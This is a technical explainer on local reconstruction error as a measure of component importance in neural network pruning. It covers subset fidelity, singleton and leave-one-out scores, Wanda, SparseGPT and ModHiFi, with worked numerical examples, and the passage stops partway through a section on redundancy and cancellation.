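# Local reconstruction error as a measure of component importance in neural networks

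## Components, local error and global error

Local reconstruction error measures how much a layer's output changes when someone removes or alters part of that layer. Researchers use it to estimate which parts of a trained neural network matter and which they can discard. It takes little compute because it involves only one layer at a time. For the same reason, it only indirectly measures the effect on the whole network's predictions, which are what people care about.

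A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, multiplies them by weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and adds up the products. It then passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A component is any removable part whose importance is uncertain. It can be a neuron, an input channel, an attention head (one of the parallel units that a language model uses to combine information from different words) or a whole layer.

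### A layer as a sum of contributions

Before the nonlinearity, each output of a layer is a plain sum with one term per input. In a linear layer, the term for a neuron is its activation times its weight. In a convolutional layer, the classic building block of image classifiers, the inputs are grids of numbers called channels. The term for a channel is that grid convolved with its kernel, a small grid of weights that slides across the channel and produces a weighted sum at each position. Kashyap, Murti and colleagues (2025), in *ModHiFi*, cover both cases with one formula:

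$$Y_c(X) = \sum_i A_{ci}(X)$$

Here $X$ is the input to the network, $Y_c$ is output channel $c$ of the layer, and $A_{ci}$ is the contribution of component $i$ to that channel. The formula omits the bias, which stays the same whichever component is removed. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, Kashyap and colleagues apply the formula to the feed-forward blocks, where each component $i$ is an intermediate neuron. They leave attention for later work.

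*ThiNet* (Luo, Wu and Lin, 2017) uses the same sum to decide which filters to delete. Each channel that enters a convolutional layer comes from exactly one filter in the layer before, so if the layer can produce nearly the same output without a given channel, an engineer can delete both the channel and the filter that made it.

This analysis holds only before the ReLU, where the components' contributions add up and the effect of removing one can be calculated with linear algebra. After the ReLU, the contributions no longer add up, and removing the same component can have a large effect for one input and none for another.

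### Three measures of the same damage

Someone who removes a component can measure the damage in three places. The local reconstruction error is the expected squared difference between the layer's original output $Y$ and its output after the removal, $Y'$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Y(X) - Y'(X)\|^2$$

The output error is the same quantity computed on the network's final outputs. The loss increase is how much worse the network does at its task, in the task's own units.

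A toy network with two layers shows how local error and global error can differ. Three neurons with activations 2, 1 and 1 feed a first layer with two output channels. They contribute 2, 1 and 1 to channel one, which sum to 4, and 2, −1 and −2 to channel two, which sum to −1. The ReLU turns (4, −1) into (4, 0). The second layer then computes a score for "cat" by adding the two numbers and a score for "dog" by doubling the second, so the network outputs 4 for cat and 0 for dog.

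Deleting the third neuron makes the channels 3 and 1. The ReLU leaves these values unchanged, and the scores become 4 and 2. The loss here is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer.

| Measure | Before | After | Damage | What the measurement takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local reconstruction error | (4, −1) | (3, 1) | 1² + 2² = 5 | the layer's inputs and weights |
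| Output error | (4, 0) | (4, 2) | 0² + 2² = 4 | a run through the rest of the network |
| Loss increase, if the picture shows a cat | 0.02 | 0.13 | +0.11 | the right answer and a loss function |
| Loss increase, if the picture shows a dog | 4.02 | 2.13 | −1.89 | the right answer and a loss function |

The local error and the output error are the same whatever the picture shows, since neither depends on the right answer, but the loss goes up in one case and down in the other. With real data, each number is an average over many inputs. The change in loss can be negative in trained networks too. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) point out in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* that removing some neurons lowers the loss, so they score a neuron by the squared change.

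Even measures of task performance can disagree. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) describes removing the second-to-last layer from a network that recognized handwritten digits. The network's mean squared error increased tenfold on the training set and by half on new data, but it classified slightly more of the new digits correctly.

Kashyap and colleagues use "global error" for the squared change in the network's predictions, which is the output error above. Other authors use "global" for the training loss. A result about one of these quantities does not automatically hold for the other.

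"Local" has a smaller ambiguity when an engineer modifies several layers in turn, because the earlier changes alter the inputs to later layers. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (Dong, Chen and Pan, 2017) computes the local error using the layer's original input. *Channel Pruning for Accelerating Very Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Sun, 2017) uses the altered input and compares the layer's output with its output in the original network, so that each layer can correct some of the error from earlier layers. The two definitions agree if only one layer changes.

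### Ablation, pruning, calibration data and perplexity

Ablation means removing or replacing a component to see what happens to the network. The replacement may be zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on another input. Researchers call this last version activation patching.

Pruning means permanently removing parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. Unstructured pruning deletes single weights scattered through the network. Structured pruning deletes whole neurons, channels or heads. Ordinary hardware can exploit structured pruning more easily, but this kind of pruning usually harms the network more than unstructured pruning of the same number of weights.

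Calibration data is the small sample of inputs on which researchers estimate local errors and scores. The inputs don't need labels. For image networks, He and colleagues found that 5,000 images were enough, sampling ten positions from each. For language models, researchers commonly use 128 passages from C4, a corpus of web text.

Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text, is the exponential of the model's average cross-entropy per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Lower perplexity is better. Kashyap and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.12 on Wikipedia text for Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. This corresponds to an average uncertainty equal to that of a choice among about five equally likely tokens.

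### Why anyone wants a local score

The obvious way to measure how much a component matters is to ablate it and measure the loss, but this takes a separate run over the data for every component. Le Cun and colleagues already considered this method too laborious for a network of about 2,600 parameters. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, describe the same obstacle in language models, where the computation required grows with the number of components times the number of prompts. *AtP* (2024) notes that large models can have billions of candidate components.

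Gradients provide a faster way to estimate ablation effects. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains networks, computes the slope of the loss with respect to every component in a single backward pass. Multiplying each slope by the size of the proposed change gives an estimate of all the ablation effects at once. The accuracy of these estimates varies a lot. Molchanov and colleagues found a correlation above 93% between their gradient scores and a reliable estimate of true importance, on networks trained to classify the ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues stress that such estimates can be far from the measured effect; in their demonstration on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Gradient scores can be useful, but they require a loss or some other score for the final prediction, which for a classifier means labelled examples.

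The developers of most public models publish the weights but withhold the training code and datasets, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) tracked downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models, and found that models that disclose their training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Kashyap and colleagues build their case on this situation, in which someone with the weights and some synthetic inputs can still compute a local error without labels or a loss function.

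The argument that local error needs no labels is weaker for language models, because the next token in any text serves as the label. A few passages are therefore enough to compute a usable loss. *Building a Nested LADDER for LLM Unstructured Post-Training Pruning* (Cuadrado Ávila, Gollini Navarrete et al., 2026) takes this approach. At each step, its method tries pruning a little more from each layer in turn, measures the whole model's perplexity on 128 passages, and keeps the change that raises perplexity least per weight removed. This is practical because each "layer" is a whole weight matrix, and the small models tested have only about 70 to 200 of those, far fewer than their neurons. A local score is most clearly useful where labels are missing or where there are too many components to test one by one.

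Dong and colleagues observe that, even when error is measured locally, deleting each weight in turn and recomputing the layer's error takes one pass over the data per weight. But before the nonlinearity, the layer's output is a sum of contributions from its weights, so the local error is a quadratic function of those weights. A single pass can therefore collect the statistics that determine the error of every possible removal.

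### From the global loss to the layer's own output

The mathematics behind those statistics is older than the local objective. Le Cun and colleagues defined the saliency of a weight as the change in the training loss when they delete it, and estimated that change from a Taylor series. Near the end of training the slope is close to zero, so the first-order term drops out. They neglected terms beyond the second order, and they neglected the cross terms that describe how two deletions interact. This leaves, for a weight $u_k$,

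$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2$$

where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The predicted damage matched the real damage until they had deleted about 30% of the weights. After that the curves separated, partly because the neglected cross terms had grown too large to ignore.

Three years later Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the cross terms. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full Hessian $H$, the table of all second derivatives of the loss. It also adjusts every surviving weight to make up for the deleted one, a step that later became standard under the name of compensation. The cost of deleting weight $w_q$ is then

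$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

Hassibi and Stork found that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they examined. Optimal Brain Damage assumes that it is diagonal. On a nine-weight network that had learned the exclusive-or function, the method could delete a weight the network needed, and no amount of retraining repaired the mistake.

The matrix $H$ is too large to compute for big networks. For VGG-16, an image classifier with 133 million weights, it would have 133 million rows and as many columns. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula but replacing the training loss with the error in a single layer's output, so that each Hessian covers only one layer. For a linear layer, this Hessian depends only on the layer's inputs, so the calculation needs no labels. They also proved a bound on the error in the final output in terms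 of the layer errors.

Two other groups took the same approach in 2017. Luo and colleagues remove channels greedily, at each step removing the one that adds least to the squared sum of everything removed so far, and then rescale the remaining channels by least squares. He and colleagues choose the channels by LASSO, a regression that pushes unneeded coefficients to zero, and also finish with least squares. *Net-Trim* (2016) had already pruned each layer separately while keeping its output within a fixed distance of the original, and a 1997 precursor had applied repeated linear regression to small networks.

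With language models, the local objective became close to a default. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) pruned models of about 175 billion parameters in under four and a half hours, removing at least half of the weights with little rise in perplexity and no retraining. They call the method "entirely local" and found it remarkable that it worked so well without any gradient from the whole model.

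Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) simplified it further in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. Their method, Wanda, scores each weight by the overall size of its contribution, calculated as the weight's absolute value times the norm of the activations it multiplies. A small weight can therefore outrank a large one if its activations are large enough. Sun and colleagues describe Wanda as Optimal Brain Damage with a local objective, and SparseGPT as the corresponding version of Optimal Brain Surgeon. With half of LLaMA-7B's weights removed, average accuracy on seven tasks was 54.2% for Wanda, 54.9% for SparseGPT and 46.9% for deleting the smallest weights, compared with 60.0% for the intact model.

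The global objective remains in use. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists gradient-based and reconstruction-based criteria as separate families, and *MOONSHOT* (2026) optimises a mixture of the two. Kashyap and colleagues turned the local error into an explicit importance score called subset fidelity, the share of a layer's output that a chosen set of components can rebuild.

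The value of a local score depends on two assumptions. The first is that scoring components one at a time identifies the right set within a layer. Wanda, like Optimal Brain Damage before it, scores components this way, although Hassibi and Stork had found that such scores selected the wrong weights. The second is that local error tracks the damage to the whole network's performance. Luo and colleagues wrote only that they "believe" a removal with little influence on the next layer's output will have little influence on overall performance.

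## How a single component is scored

Kashyap and colleagues define importance through a reconstruction problem. Take one output channel of one layer, keep some of the components that feed it, delete the others, and rescale the kept contributions until their sum comes as close as possible to the original output. The subset fidelity of the kept set $S$ is the share of the output's energy that this best attempt recovers:

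$$\mathrm{FS}(S)=\max_{\delta}\left(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|Y-\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i A_i\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|Y\|^2}\right)$$

$Y$ is the channel's original output, $A_i$ is the contribution of component $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the factor that multiplies $A_i$. "Energy" means squared size averaged over inputs. Fidelity is 1 when the kept set rebuilds the output perfectly and 0 when it does no better than an output of all zeros.

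For example, a layer might have two components and receive four equally likely inputs. Component 1 contributes 2, 2, 2 and −2, and component 2 contributes 1 every time. The output is 3, 3, 3 and −1, and its energy is (9 + 9 + 9 + 1)/4 = 7. If we delete component 2 and leave component 1 unchanged, the output is off by 1 on every input, so the error is 1 and the recovered share is 1 − 1/7, or 0.857. Multiplying component 1 by 1.25 reduces the error to 0.75 and raises the share to 0.893. The best scaling factor is 1.25, so the set containing only component 1 has a fidelity of 0.893.

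### The similarity matrix and the best compensation

There is no need to search for the factor 1.25. It follows from the similarity matrix $Q$, whose entries are the expected inner products between pairs of contributions:

$$Q_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\,\langle A_i,A_j\rangle$$

An off-diagonal entry is positive when two components tend to push the output in the same direction, and negative when they tend to cancel. The diagonal entry $Q_{ii}$ is the contribution energy of component $i$. In the example,

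$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The output is the sum of the contributions, so the entries of $Q$ sum to the output energy, which is 7 here. The sum of row $i$, written $(Q\mathbf 1)_i$, is the expected inner product between contribution $i$ and the whole output. The two row sums here are 5 and 2.

Now let $u_i = 1-\delta_i$ be the part of contribution $i$ that is missing from the rebuilt output. For each component in the removed set $R$, all of it is missing, so $u_i=1$. For a kept component we can choose $u_i$ freely. The reconstruction error is

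$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_i u_iA_i\Big\|^2=u^\top Q\,u = u_S^\top Q_{SS}u_S+2u_S^\top Q_{SR}\mathbf 1+\text{constant}$$

where $Q_{SS}$ is the block of $Q$ for pairs of kept components and $Q_{SR}$ is the block that pairs kept components with removed ones. This is a quadratic bowl in $u_S$. Setting its slope to zero gives $Q_{SS}u_S=-Q_{SR}\mathbf 1$, and therefore

$$\delta_S=\mathbf 1+Q_{SS}^{-1}\,Q_{SR}\,\mathbf 1$$

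This is an ordinary least-squares regression, without an intercept, of the sum of the removed components on the kept components. Each kept component's factor starts at 1 and rises or falls depending on its overlap with the removed part. The inverse of $Q_{SS}$ prevents two similar components from both compensating for the same loss. If the kept and removed components do not overlap, every factor stays at 1 and compensation does not reduce the error. With only component 1 kept, the formula gives 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, as before. With only component 2 kept, it gives 1 + 1/1 = 2.

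The compensation adds no computation once the network is running, because multiplying a contribution by $\delta_i$ is the same as multiplying the weight that produces it. El Halabi, Srinivas and Lacoste-Julien (2022) had already used the same objective in a slightly different form in *Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization*. They choose one set of neurons for all output channels and fit new outgoing weights for the neurons they keep, adding to each kept weight a combination of the deleted neurons' weights. For a linear layer without zero weights, their objective is the sum over output channels of subset fidelity times output energy. The methods differ for convolutions, where El Halabi and colleagues refit every number in a kernel, while Kashyap and colleagues rescale the whole kernel by one factor.

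### Why fidelity lies between 0 and 1 and never falls

The upper limit holds because a squared error cannot be negative. The lower limit holds because setting every $\delta_i$ to zero makes the error equal to the output energy, which gives a fidelity of 0, and the best choice of factors cannot give a lower fidelity.

Adding components to a set can never lower its fidelity. Setting the new components' factors to zero recovers any reconstruction possible with the smaller set, so the larger set's lowest error cannot be higher.

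Both proofs depend on the compensation. Suppose one component contributes a signal plus noise, a second contributes exactly minus that noise, and the signal and noise are independent with energy 1 each. The output is the pure signal. Without compensation, keeping only the second component gives an error of 2 against an output energy of 1, so the share recovered is −1, worse than keeping nothing. With compensation, the best factor for that component is 0, so its fidelity is 0.

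Kashyap and colleagues call a set of at most $k$ components a HiFi ("high fidelity") set if its fidelity reaches a chosen threshold. To find out whether small HiFi sets exist, they drew 1,000 random subsets of each size in the layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and recorded the highest fidelity for each size. Random search can only underestimate the true maximum, but in at least half of the layers it found sets with no more than a fifth of the components and a fidelity of around 0.8. Fewer layers had such sets when the network was trained on a harder task. With the small language model OPT-125M, they could test only 100 subsets of each size, and the results were noisier but similar.

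### What one component can rebuild alone

The singleton score is the subset fidelity of a set with a single member. The compensation problem now has one unknown, usually written $\alpha_i$, and the best value is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle Y,A_i\rangle}{\mathbb{E}\,\|A_i\|^2}=\frac{(Q\mathbf 1)_i}{Q_{ii}}$$

The error at this value is $\mathbf 1^\top Q\mathbf 1-(Q\mathbf 1)_i^2/Q_{ii}$, where $\mathbf 1^\top Q\mathbf 1$ is the sum of all entries of $Q$. Dividing by that sum and subtracting from 1 gives the score:

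$$s_i=\frac{(Q\mathbf 1)_i^2}{Q_{ii}\;\mathbf 1^\top Q\,\mathbf 1}$$

In the example, component 1 scores 25/(4 × 7) = 0.893 and component 2 scores 4/(1 × 7) = 0.571.

The formula divides the squared inner product of the contribution and the output by the product of their squared lengths. The singleton score is therefore the squared cosine of the angle between the contribution and the whole output, measured across all inputs. It is also the $R^2$ from regressing the output on that contribution alone, without an intercept.

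Singleton scores need not sum to 1, so they can't be read as shares of a total. The two scores in the example sum to 1.464 because the components overlap and both scores include the overlap. Scores can also sum to less than 1. In the signal-and-noise layer, the first component scores 0.5 and the second scores 0, even though the two together rebuild the output exactly.

The second component scores zero because it is useless alone, but deleting it leaves the noise in the output. Even the best rescaling of the first component then loses half of the output's energy. A low singleton score therefore does not show that a component is safe to remove.

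A high score can also mislead, because a cosine measures direction and ignores length. Suppose the output is the sum of two components' contributions, and one contribution is always exactly a thousandth of the other. Both components have a singleton score of 1. The smaller one scores 1 because multiplying its contribution by 1,001 would reproduce the output, but removing it would shrink the output by only about 0.1%.

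### What the layer loses without it

The leave-one-out error approaches the question from the other side. It is the error that remains after deleting one component and optimally rescaling all the others. In the notation above, this means minimizing $u^\top Qu$ with $u_i$ fixed at 1. The solution is

$$e_i=\frac{1}{(Q^{-1})_{ii}}$$

This is the energy of the part of $A_i$ that no combination of the other contributions can reproduce. In the example, it is 3 for component 1 and 0.75 for component 2.

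The formula is Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon score, applied to a layer's output instead of the training loss. In a linear layer, each contribution is a weight times an activation, so $e_i$ becomes the squared weight divided by a diagonal entry of the inverse of the activations' inner-product matrix. *Optimal Brain Compression* (2022) uses this layer-wise version. It repeatedly removes the weight with the lowest score and updates the rest, which makes each step exactly optimal given the steps before it.

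With only two components, the leave-one-out error for one is the amount by which the other's singleton score falls short of perfect. Deleting component 2 leaves only component 1 with its best scaling, so the error of 0.75 equals the shortfall in component 1's singleton score. The two measures therefore always rank two components the same way, but they can disagree when there are three or more.

Suppose components 1 and 2 make identical contributions with energy 4 each, and component 3 makes an unrelated contribution with energy 1. The output energy is 17. Components 1 and 2 each have a singleton score of 64/68, or 0.941, and component 3 has a score of 1/17, or 0.059. The leave-one-out errors are 0, 0 and 1, because doubling either duplicate exactly replaces the other. Deleting the component with the lowest singleton score removes component 3 and loses an energy of 1 that the other components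 can't restore. Deleting by leave-one-out error instead removes a duplicate, and the output can still be reconstructed exactly. The errors must then be recomputed, because the remaining duplicate's contribution has doubled, giving it an energy of 16 that nothing else can replace, so its leave-one-out error rises from 0 to 16.

The formula for $e_i$ fails for exact duplicates because $Q$ then has no inverse. The least-squares problem still has the answer 0, and adding a tiny amount to the diagonal of $Q$ makes the formula return a value close to 0.

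### Contribution energy and Wanda's score

The simplest score is the diagonal entry $Q_{ii}$. This contribution energy is the local reconstruction error from deleting component $i$ without adjusting anything else to compensate. Offergeld, Chidiac and colleagues (2024) point out in *Subspace Node Pruning* that the leave-one-out error is never larger than the energy, and equals it only when the component is uncorrelated with all the others. In the example, the energies are 4 and 1, and the leave-one-out errors are 3 and 0.75. Each difference is the part of the energy that the other component can replace.

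Offergeld and colleagues also show that many published importance scores multiply the squared size of a unit's activation by some measure of how sensitive the network is to that unit. If the sensitivity is 1, the score is activation energy. If it is the squared length of the unit's outgoing weight vector, the score is contribution energy summed over all output channels. Measuring sensitivity with gradients or second derivatives of the loss gives the scores derived from Optimal Brain Damage.

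Wanda, the pruning method of Sun and colleagues, scores each weight by $|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$. The square of this score is the weight's contribution energy, apart from a constant factor for the number of tokens. Sun and colleagues reach the same result from SparseGPT's criterion, a leave-one-out error with some regularization. If we drop the regularization and keep only the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it, the criterion becomes the square of Wanda's score. Sun and colleagues also report that the Euclidean norm tended to work better than the alternatives they tried, and suggest this may be because it is smoother. Another possible reason is that only the Euclidean norm makes the score equal to the square root of an actual reconstruction error.

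Wanda's score has the practical advantage of being faster to compute. The time it takes grows with the square of the layer's width, while the leave-one-out error needs a matrix inverse, whose computation time grows with the cube. Sun and colleagues found that computing their score could be 300 times faster than computing SparseGPT's.

Including the outgoing weights also keeps a score from depending on the arbitrary scale of a neuron's activation. In a ReLU network, an engineer can multiply a neuron's activation by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing what the network computes. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested whether this change affects which units pruning scores select. He rescaled the 256 units feeding the final layer of a small image classifier by random factors between 0.01 and 100, and compared the half of the units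 that each score selected before and after. Activation variance selected sets with an overlap of 0.346, compared with about 0.333 for random selection. Activation variance times the squared length of the outgoing weights, a version of contribution energy with the average removed, selected the same set every time. Rescaling doesn't affect singleton scores or leave-one-out errors either, since they depend only on the contributions, which stay the same.

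### What ModHiFi computes

ModHiFi, the algorithm that Kashyap and colleagues build on subset fidelity, uses these scores to prune a network or to make a classifier forget a class. It works in four steps:

1. Run a sample of inputs through the network and score every component for each output channel.
2. For each output channel, select the $k$ components with the highest scores.
3. For pruning, delete the components that no output channel selected. For unlearning, compute the scores on images of the unwanted class only, and set the weights of the selected components to zero.
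4. After pruning, apply the compensation formula to the components that remain.

Selecting the top $k$ is provably optimal only when the contributions to a channel do not overlap. The scores the algorithm computes in the first step are also not quite the singleton scores in the theory.

The paper describes the score for image classifiers in three ways. The algorithm's listing calls for the singleton score $s_i$. The main text describes estimating $\alpha_i$, and adds that a large $\alpha_i$ indicates a high-fidelity component. The appendix on implementation gives the inner product between the contribution and the output, $(Q\mathbf 1)_i$. These are different quantities, as the first example shows:

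| Quantity | Formula | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton score | $(Q\mathbf 1)_i^2/(Q_{ii}\,\mathbf 1^\top Q\mathbf 1)$ | 0.893 | 0.571 |
| Leave-one-out error | $1/(Q^{-1})_{ii}$ | 3 | 0.75 |
| Contribution energy | $Q_{ii}$ | 4 | 1 |
| Inner product with the output | $(Q\mathbf 1)_i$ | 5 | 2 |
| Scaling coefficient $\alpha$ | $(Q\mathbf 1)_i/Q_{ii}$ | 1.25 | 2 |

Every row except the last ranks component 1 first. The remark about $\alpha$ is wrong as a general rule, because $\alpha_i$ is the factor by which a component must be scaled to match the whole output, and a smaller component needs a larger factor. Among components with equal energy, a larger $\alpha$ does mean a higher score, since $s_i=\alpha_i^2Q_{ii}/\mathbf 1^\top Q\mathbf 1$. But if the contributions do not overlap, which is the one condition that guarantees the top-$k$ choice, then $(Q\mathbf 1)_i=Q_{ii}$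 and every $\alpha_i$ equals 1, so $\alpha$ cannot be used to rank the components.

The inner product is a more sensible shortcut. Its square equals the singleton score times the contribution energy times the output energy, so it accounts for both the contribution's alignment with the output and its size. The component a thousandth the size of its neighbor would get a very low value. Inner products also sum exactly to the output energy (5 + 2 = 7), which singleton scores do not. An inner product can still be zero for a component that the layer needs, such as the noise canceller.

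For networks with BatchNorm, a step that subtracts each channel's average and divides by its spread, Kashyap and colleagues first centre the contributions. They replace each entry of $Q$ with

$$\tilde Q_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\,\langle A_i,A_j\rangle-\langle\mathbb{E}A_i,\mathbb{E}A_j\rangle$$

Centring can change the scores a great deal. In the example, component 2 contributes 1 for every input, so after centring, its energy and its inner product with the output are both 0, while both are 3 for component 1. If BatchNorm follows the layer, 0 is the right score for component 2, because deleting it shifts the output by a constant that BatchNorm subtracts once its stored average is updated. Kashyap and colleagues make this update after pruning.

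### The shortcut for language models

Kashyap and colleagues report that the scores are harder to estimate for language models because of the models' size and the range of the numbers in them, so for these models they use a Cholesky-based heuristic. They decompose $Q$ as $LL^\top$, where $L$ has only zeros above its diagonal, and approximate the fidelity of component $i$ by the squared length of row $i$ of $L$.

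But the squared length of that row is just the diagonal entry of $Q$:

$$\|L_i\|^2=\sum_j L_{ij}^2=(LL^\top)_{ii}=Q_{ii}$$

For the example,

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&0.866\end{pmatrix}$$

and the squared row lengths are 4 and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which are the contribution energies. Kashyap and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of $Q$ before decomposing it, but this raises every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking alone. The decomposition is unnecessary, and all the information about overlap between components drops out of the score.

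For language models, ModHiFi ranks the neurons that feed an output channel by the square of Wanda's score. Wanda deletes individual weights and leaves the others unchanged, while ModHiFi deletes whole neurons and then compensates using least squares. ModHiFi's results on Llama-2-7B are therefore evidence about contribution energy combined with compensation, and provide little evidence about the singleton score. The combination is also slightly mismatched, because the energy measures the damage from a deletion without compensation.

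The squared diagonal entries of $L$ from the same decomposition, 4 and 0.75, are more useful. Each is the energy that remains in a component's contribution after subtracting the part that earlier components can reproduce. For the last component in the order, this is exactly the leave-one-out error. Offergeld and colleagues build their method on these residuals, using a close relative of the Cholesky decomposition. They first sort the units by leave-one-out score, placing those that add the least last.

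### Data, regularization and computing time

For image classifiers, Kashyap and colleagues estimate the scores on 2% of their synthetic images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, this is 2,000 images, or 200 per class. For language models, they use 128 passages of 1,024 tokens each. To test whether sample size affects the scores, they used 0.2%, 0.5% and 2% of the data, with three random draws for each size, on ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. The scores were stable across all three sizes. The same test included untrained networks, where almost all components had very small scores and a few had much larger ones.

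The compensation can be unstable even when the scores, which are built from averages, are stable. It requires the inverse of $Q_{SS}$, and when kept components nearly duplicate each other, a small error in $Q$ can become a large error in the inverse. Kashyap and colleagues note that the matrix may be close to singular in practice, and add $\lambda=10^{-4}$ to its diagonal before solving. Because this amount is fixed, it has more influence in layers where the contributions are small. El Halabi and colleagues similarly note that their guarantee requires the neurons' activations to be linearly independent across the sample, which is likely only when there are more samples than neurons.

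Computing the compensation also takes much longer than computing the scores. Scoring a ResNet-50 with 2,000 images took two to five minutes on one GPU and used 32 to 51 gigabytes of its memory. Computing the compensation took 60 minutes on four GPUs for the CIFAR networks and 90 minutes for ImageNet, or roughly a minute per layer. The computation needed for scoring grows in proportion to the number of layers, whereas for DFPC, an earlier method for pruning without training data, it grows with the square of that number. The greedy search of El Halabi and colleagues, which re-evaluates the remaining candidates each time it adds a neuron, needs about as much computation to select $k$ neurons as $k$ passes through the next layer.

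Choosing $k$ does not fix the size of the pruned network. Each output channel selects its own components, and if the channels together select every input, none can be removed. Kashyap and colleagues still found reasonable savings, and they repeat the procedure when they want to remove more.

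## When ranking components one at a time finds the best set

Pruning needs a set of components to keep, while a score only puts components in order. The usual way to get from one to the other is to keep the $k$ components with the highest scores. What an engineer actually wants is the set with the highest subset fidelity among all sets of that size:

$$S^\star=\arg\max_{|S|=k}\mathrm{FS}(S)$$

Checking every set is infeasible, because a layer with 64 components has about $1.8\times10^{18}$ subsets of size 32. Cleverer exact methods don't help much either. Finding the best set is equivalent to choosing the $k$ predictors that best explain a target in a linear regression, where the predictors are the contributions and the target is the layer's output. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, and El Halabi and colleagues both point out that this problem is NP-hard, which means that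 no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of components.

Kashyap and colleagues reach the same conclusion by treating $Q$ as the weights of a graph and the best set as a clique, a group of $k$ nodes that are all connected to each other. Their argument fits deletion without compensation, where the error is a sum of entries of $Q$. With compensation, the error involves the inverse of $Q_{SS}$, and the regression argument applies instead.

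### The case where ranking is exactly right

Suppose that every off-diagonal entry of $Q$ (every "cross term") is zero. Compensation then changes nothing, so the error from a deletion is the sum of the deleted energies, and therefore

$$\mathrm{FS}(S)=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}Q_{ii}}{\sum_j Q_{jj}}$$

The row sum $(Q\mathbf 1)_i$ is now $Q_{ii}$, so the singleton score becomes $s_i=Q_{ii}/\sum_jQ_{jj}$. The fidelity of a set is the sum of its members' singleton scores, so no set of $k$ components has higher fidelity than the $k$ with the highest scores. Kashyap and colleagues base ModHiFi on this theorem.

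Contribution energy and leave-one-out error also equal $Q_{ii}$ in this case, so all three scores give the same ranking. The theorem therefore supports Wanda's score as much as the singleton score.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When $k=1$, the component with the top singleton score is the right choice for any $Q$, because the singleton score is defined as the fidelity of a one-component set.

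The theorem also covers only one output channel at a time, while pruning removes a component from the whole layer. ModHiFi keeps the top $k$ components for each channel and deletes those that aren't in the top $k$ for any channel. This can miss the best set even without cross terms. Suppose three components feed two channels. Component A has energy 5 in the first channel and 0 in the second, B has 0 in the first and 5 in the second, and C has 4 in both. With $k=1$, ModHiFi keeps A and B and deletes C, which loses 8 in total. Keeping A and C instead would lose only 5.

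### What zero cross terms demand

Kashyap and colleagues describe the components in their theorem as uncorrelated, but the theorem requires zero inner products, which differ from covariances when the averages are not zero. In the earlier two-component example, the second component contributes 1 for every input, so its covariance with anything is zero, yet its inner product with the first component is 1. Statistically independent contributions also violate the condition unless at least one of the two averages is zero.

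In a linear layer that takes its inputs from a ReLU, the cross term between units $i$ and $j$ is the product of their two outgoing weights and the average of the product of their activations. Because ReLU activations are never negative, this average is zero only if the two units are never active for the same input, which is almost never the case. Otherwise, the cross term is zero only if one of the weights is zero.

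Cross terms can account for most of the output energy even when the units are independent. Suppose there are 100 independent units, each with a standard normal input to its ReLU and an outgoing weight of 1. Each unit then has an energy of 0.5, and each pair has an inner product of $1/(2\pi)$, about 0.159. The diagonal of $Q$ sums to 50 and the 9,900 other entries sum to 1,576, so the cross terms make up 97% of the output energy. If the weights had mixed signs, the off-diagonal entries would partly cancel in the sum, but none would be zero.

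This argument applies to linear layers and to convolutions with 1×1 kernels. It doesn't apply to larger kernels because they can contain both positive and negative weights, so the contributions of two channels might happen to have an inner product of zero. It also doesn't apply to Llama-2, since the neurons in its feed-forward blocks can output negative values.

Centring the contributions, as ModHiFi does for networks with BatchNorm, removes the part of each cross term that comes from the averages. Independent units then satisfy the condition, but units that respond to similar features do not, because their activations still rise and fall together. Centring can also create a cross term where there was none. Two units that are never active together have an inner product of zero but a negative covariance, because whenever one is active the other is inactive.

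### Redundancy and cancellation

Ranking can fail in two opposite ways, and three components are enough to show each. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be non-overlapping signals, each with energy 1.

The redundant layer resembles the earlier example with duplicates. Its contributions are $2u$, $2u$ and $1.5v$, and its output has an energy of 18.25. Each copy of $2u$ has a singleton score of 16/18.25, or 0.877, and the third component has a score of 0.123. Ranking therefore keeps both copies, which together still rebuild only 0.877 of the output, although one copy and the third component could rebuild all of it.

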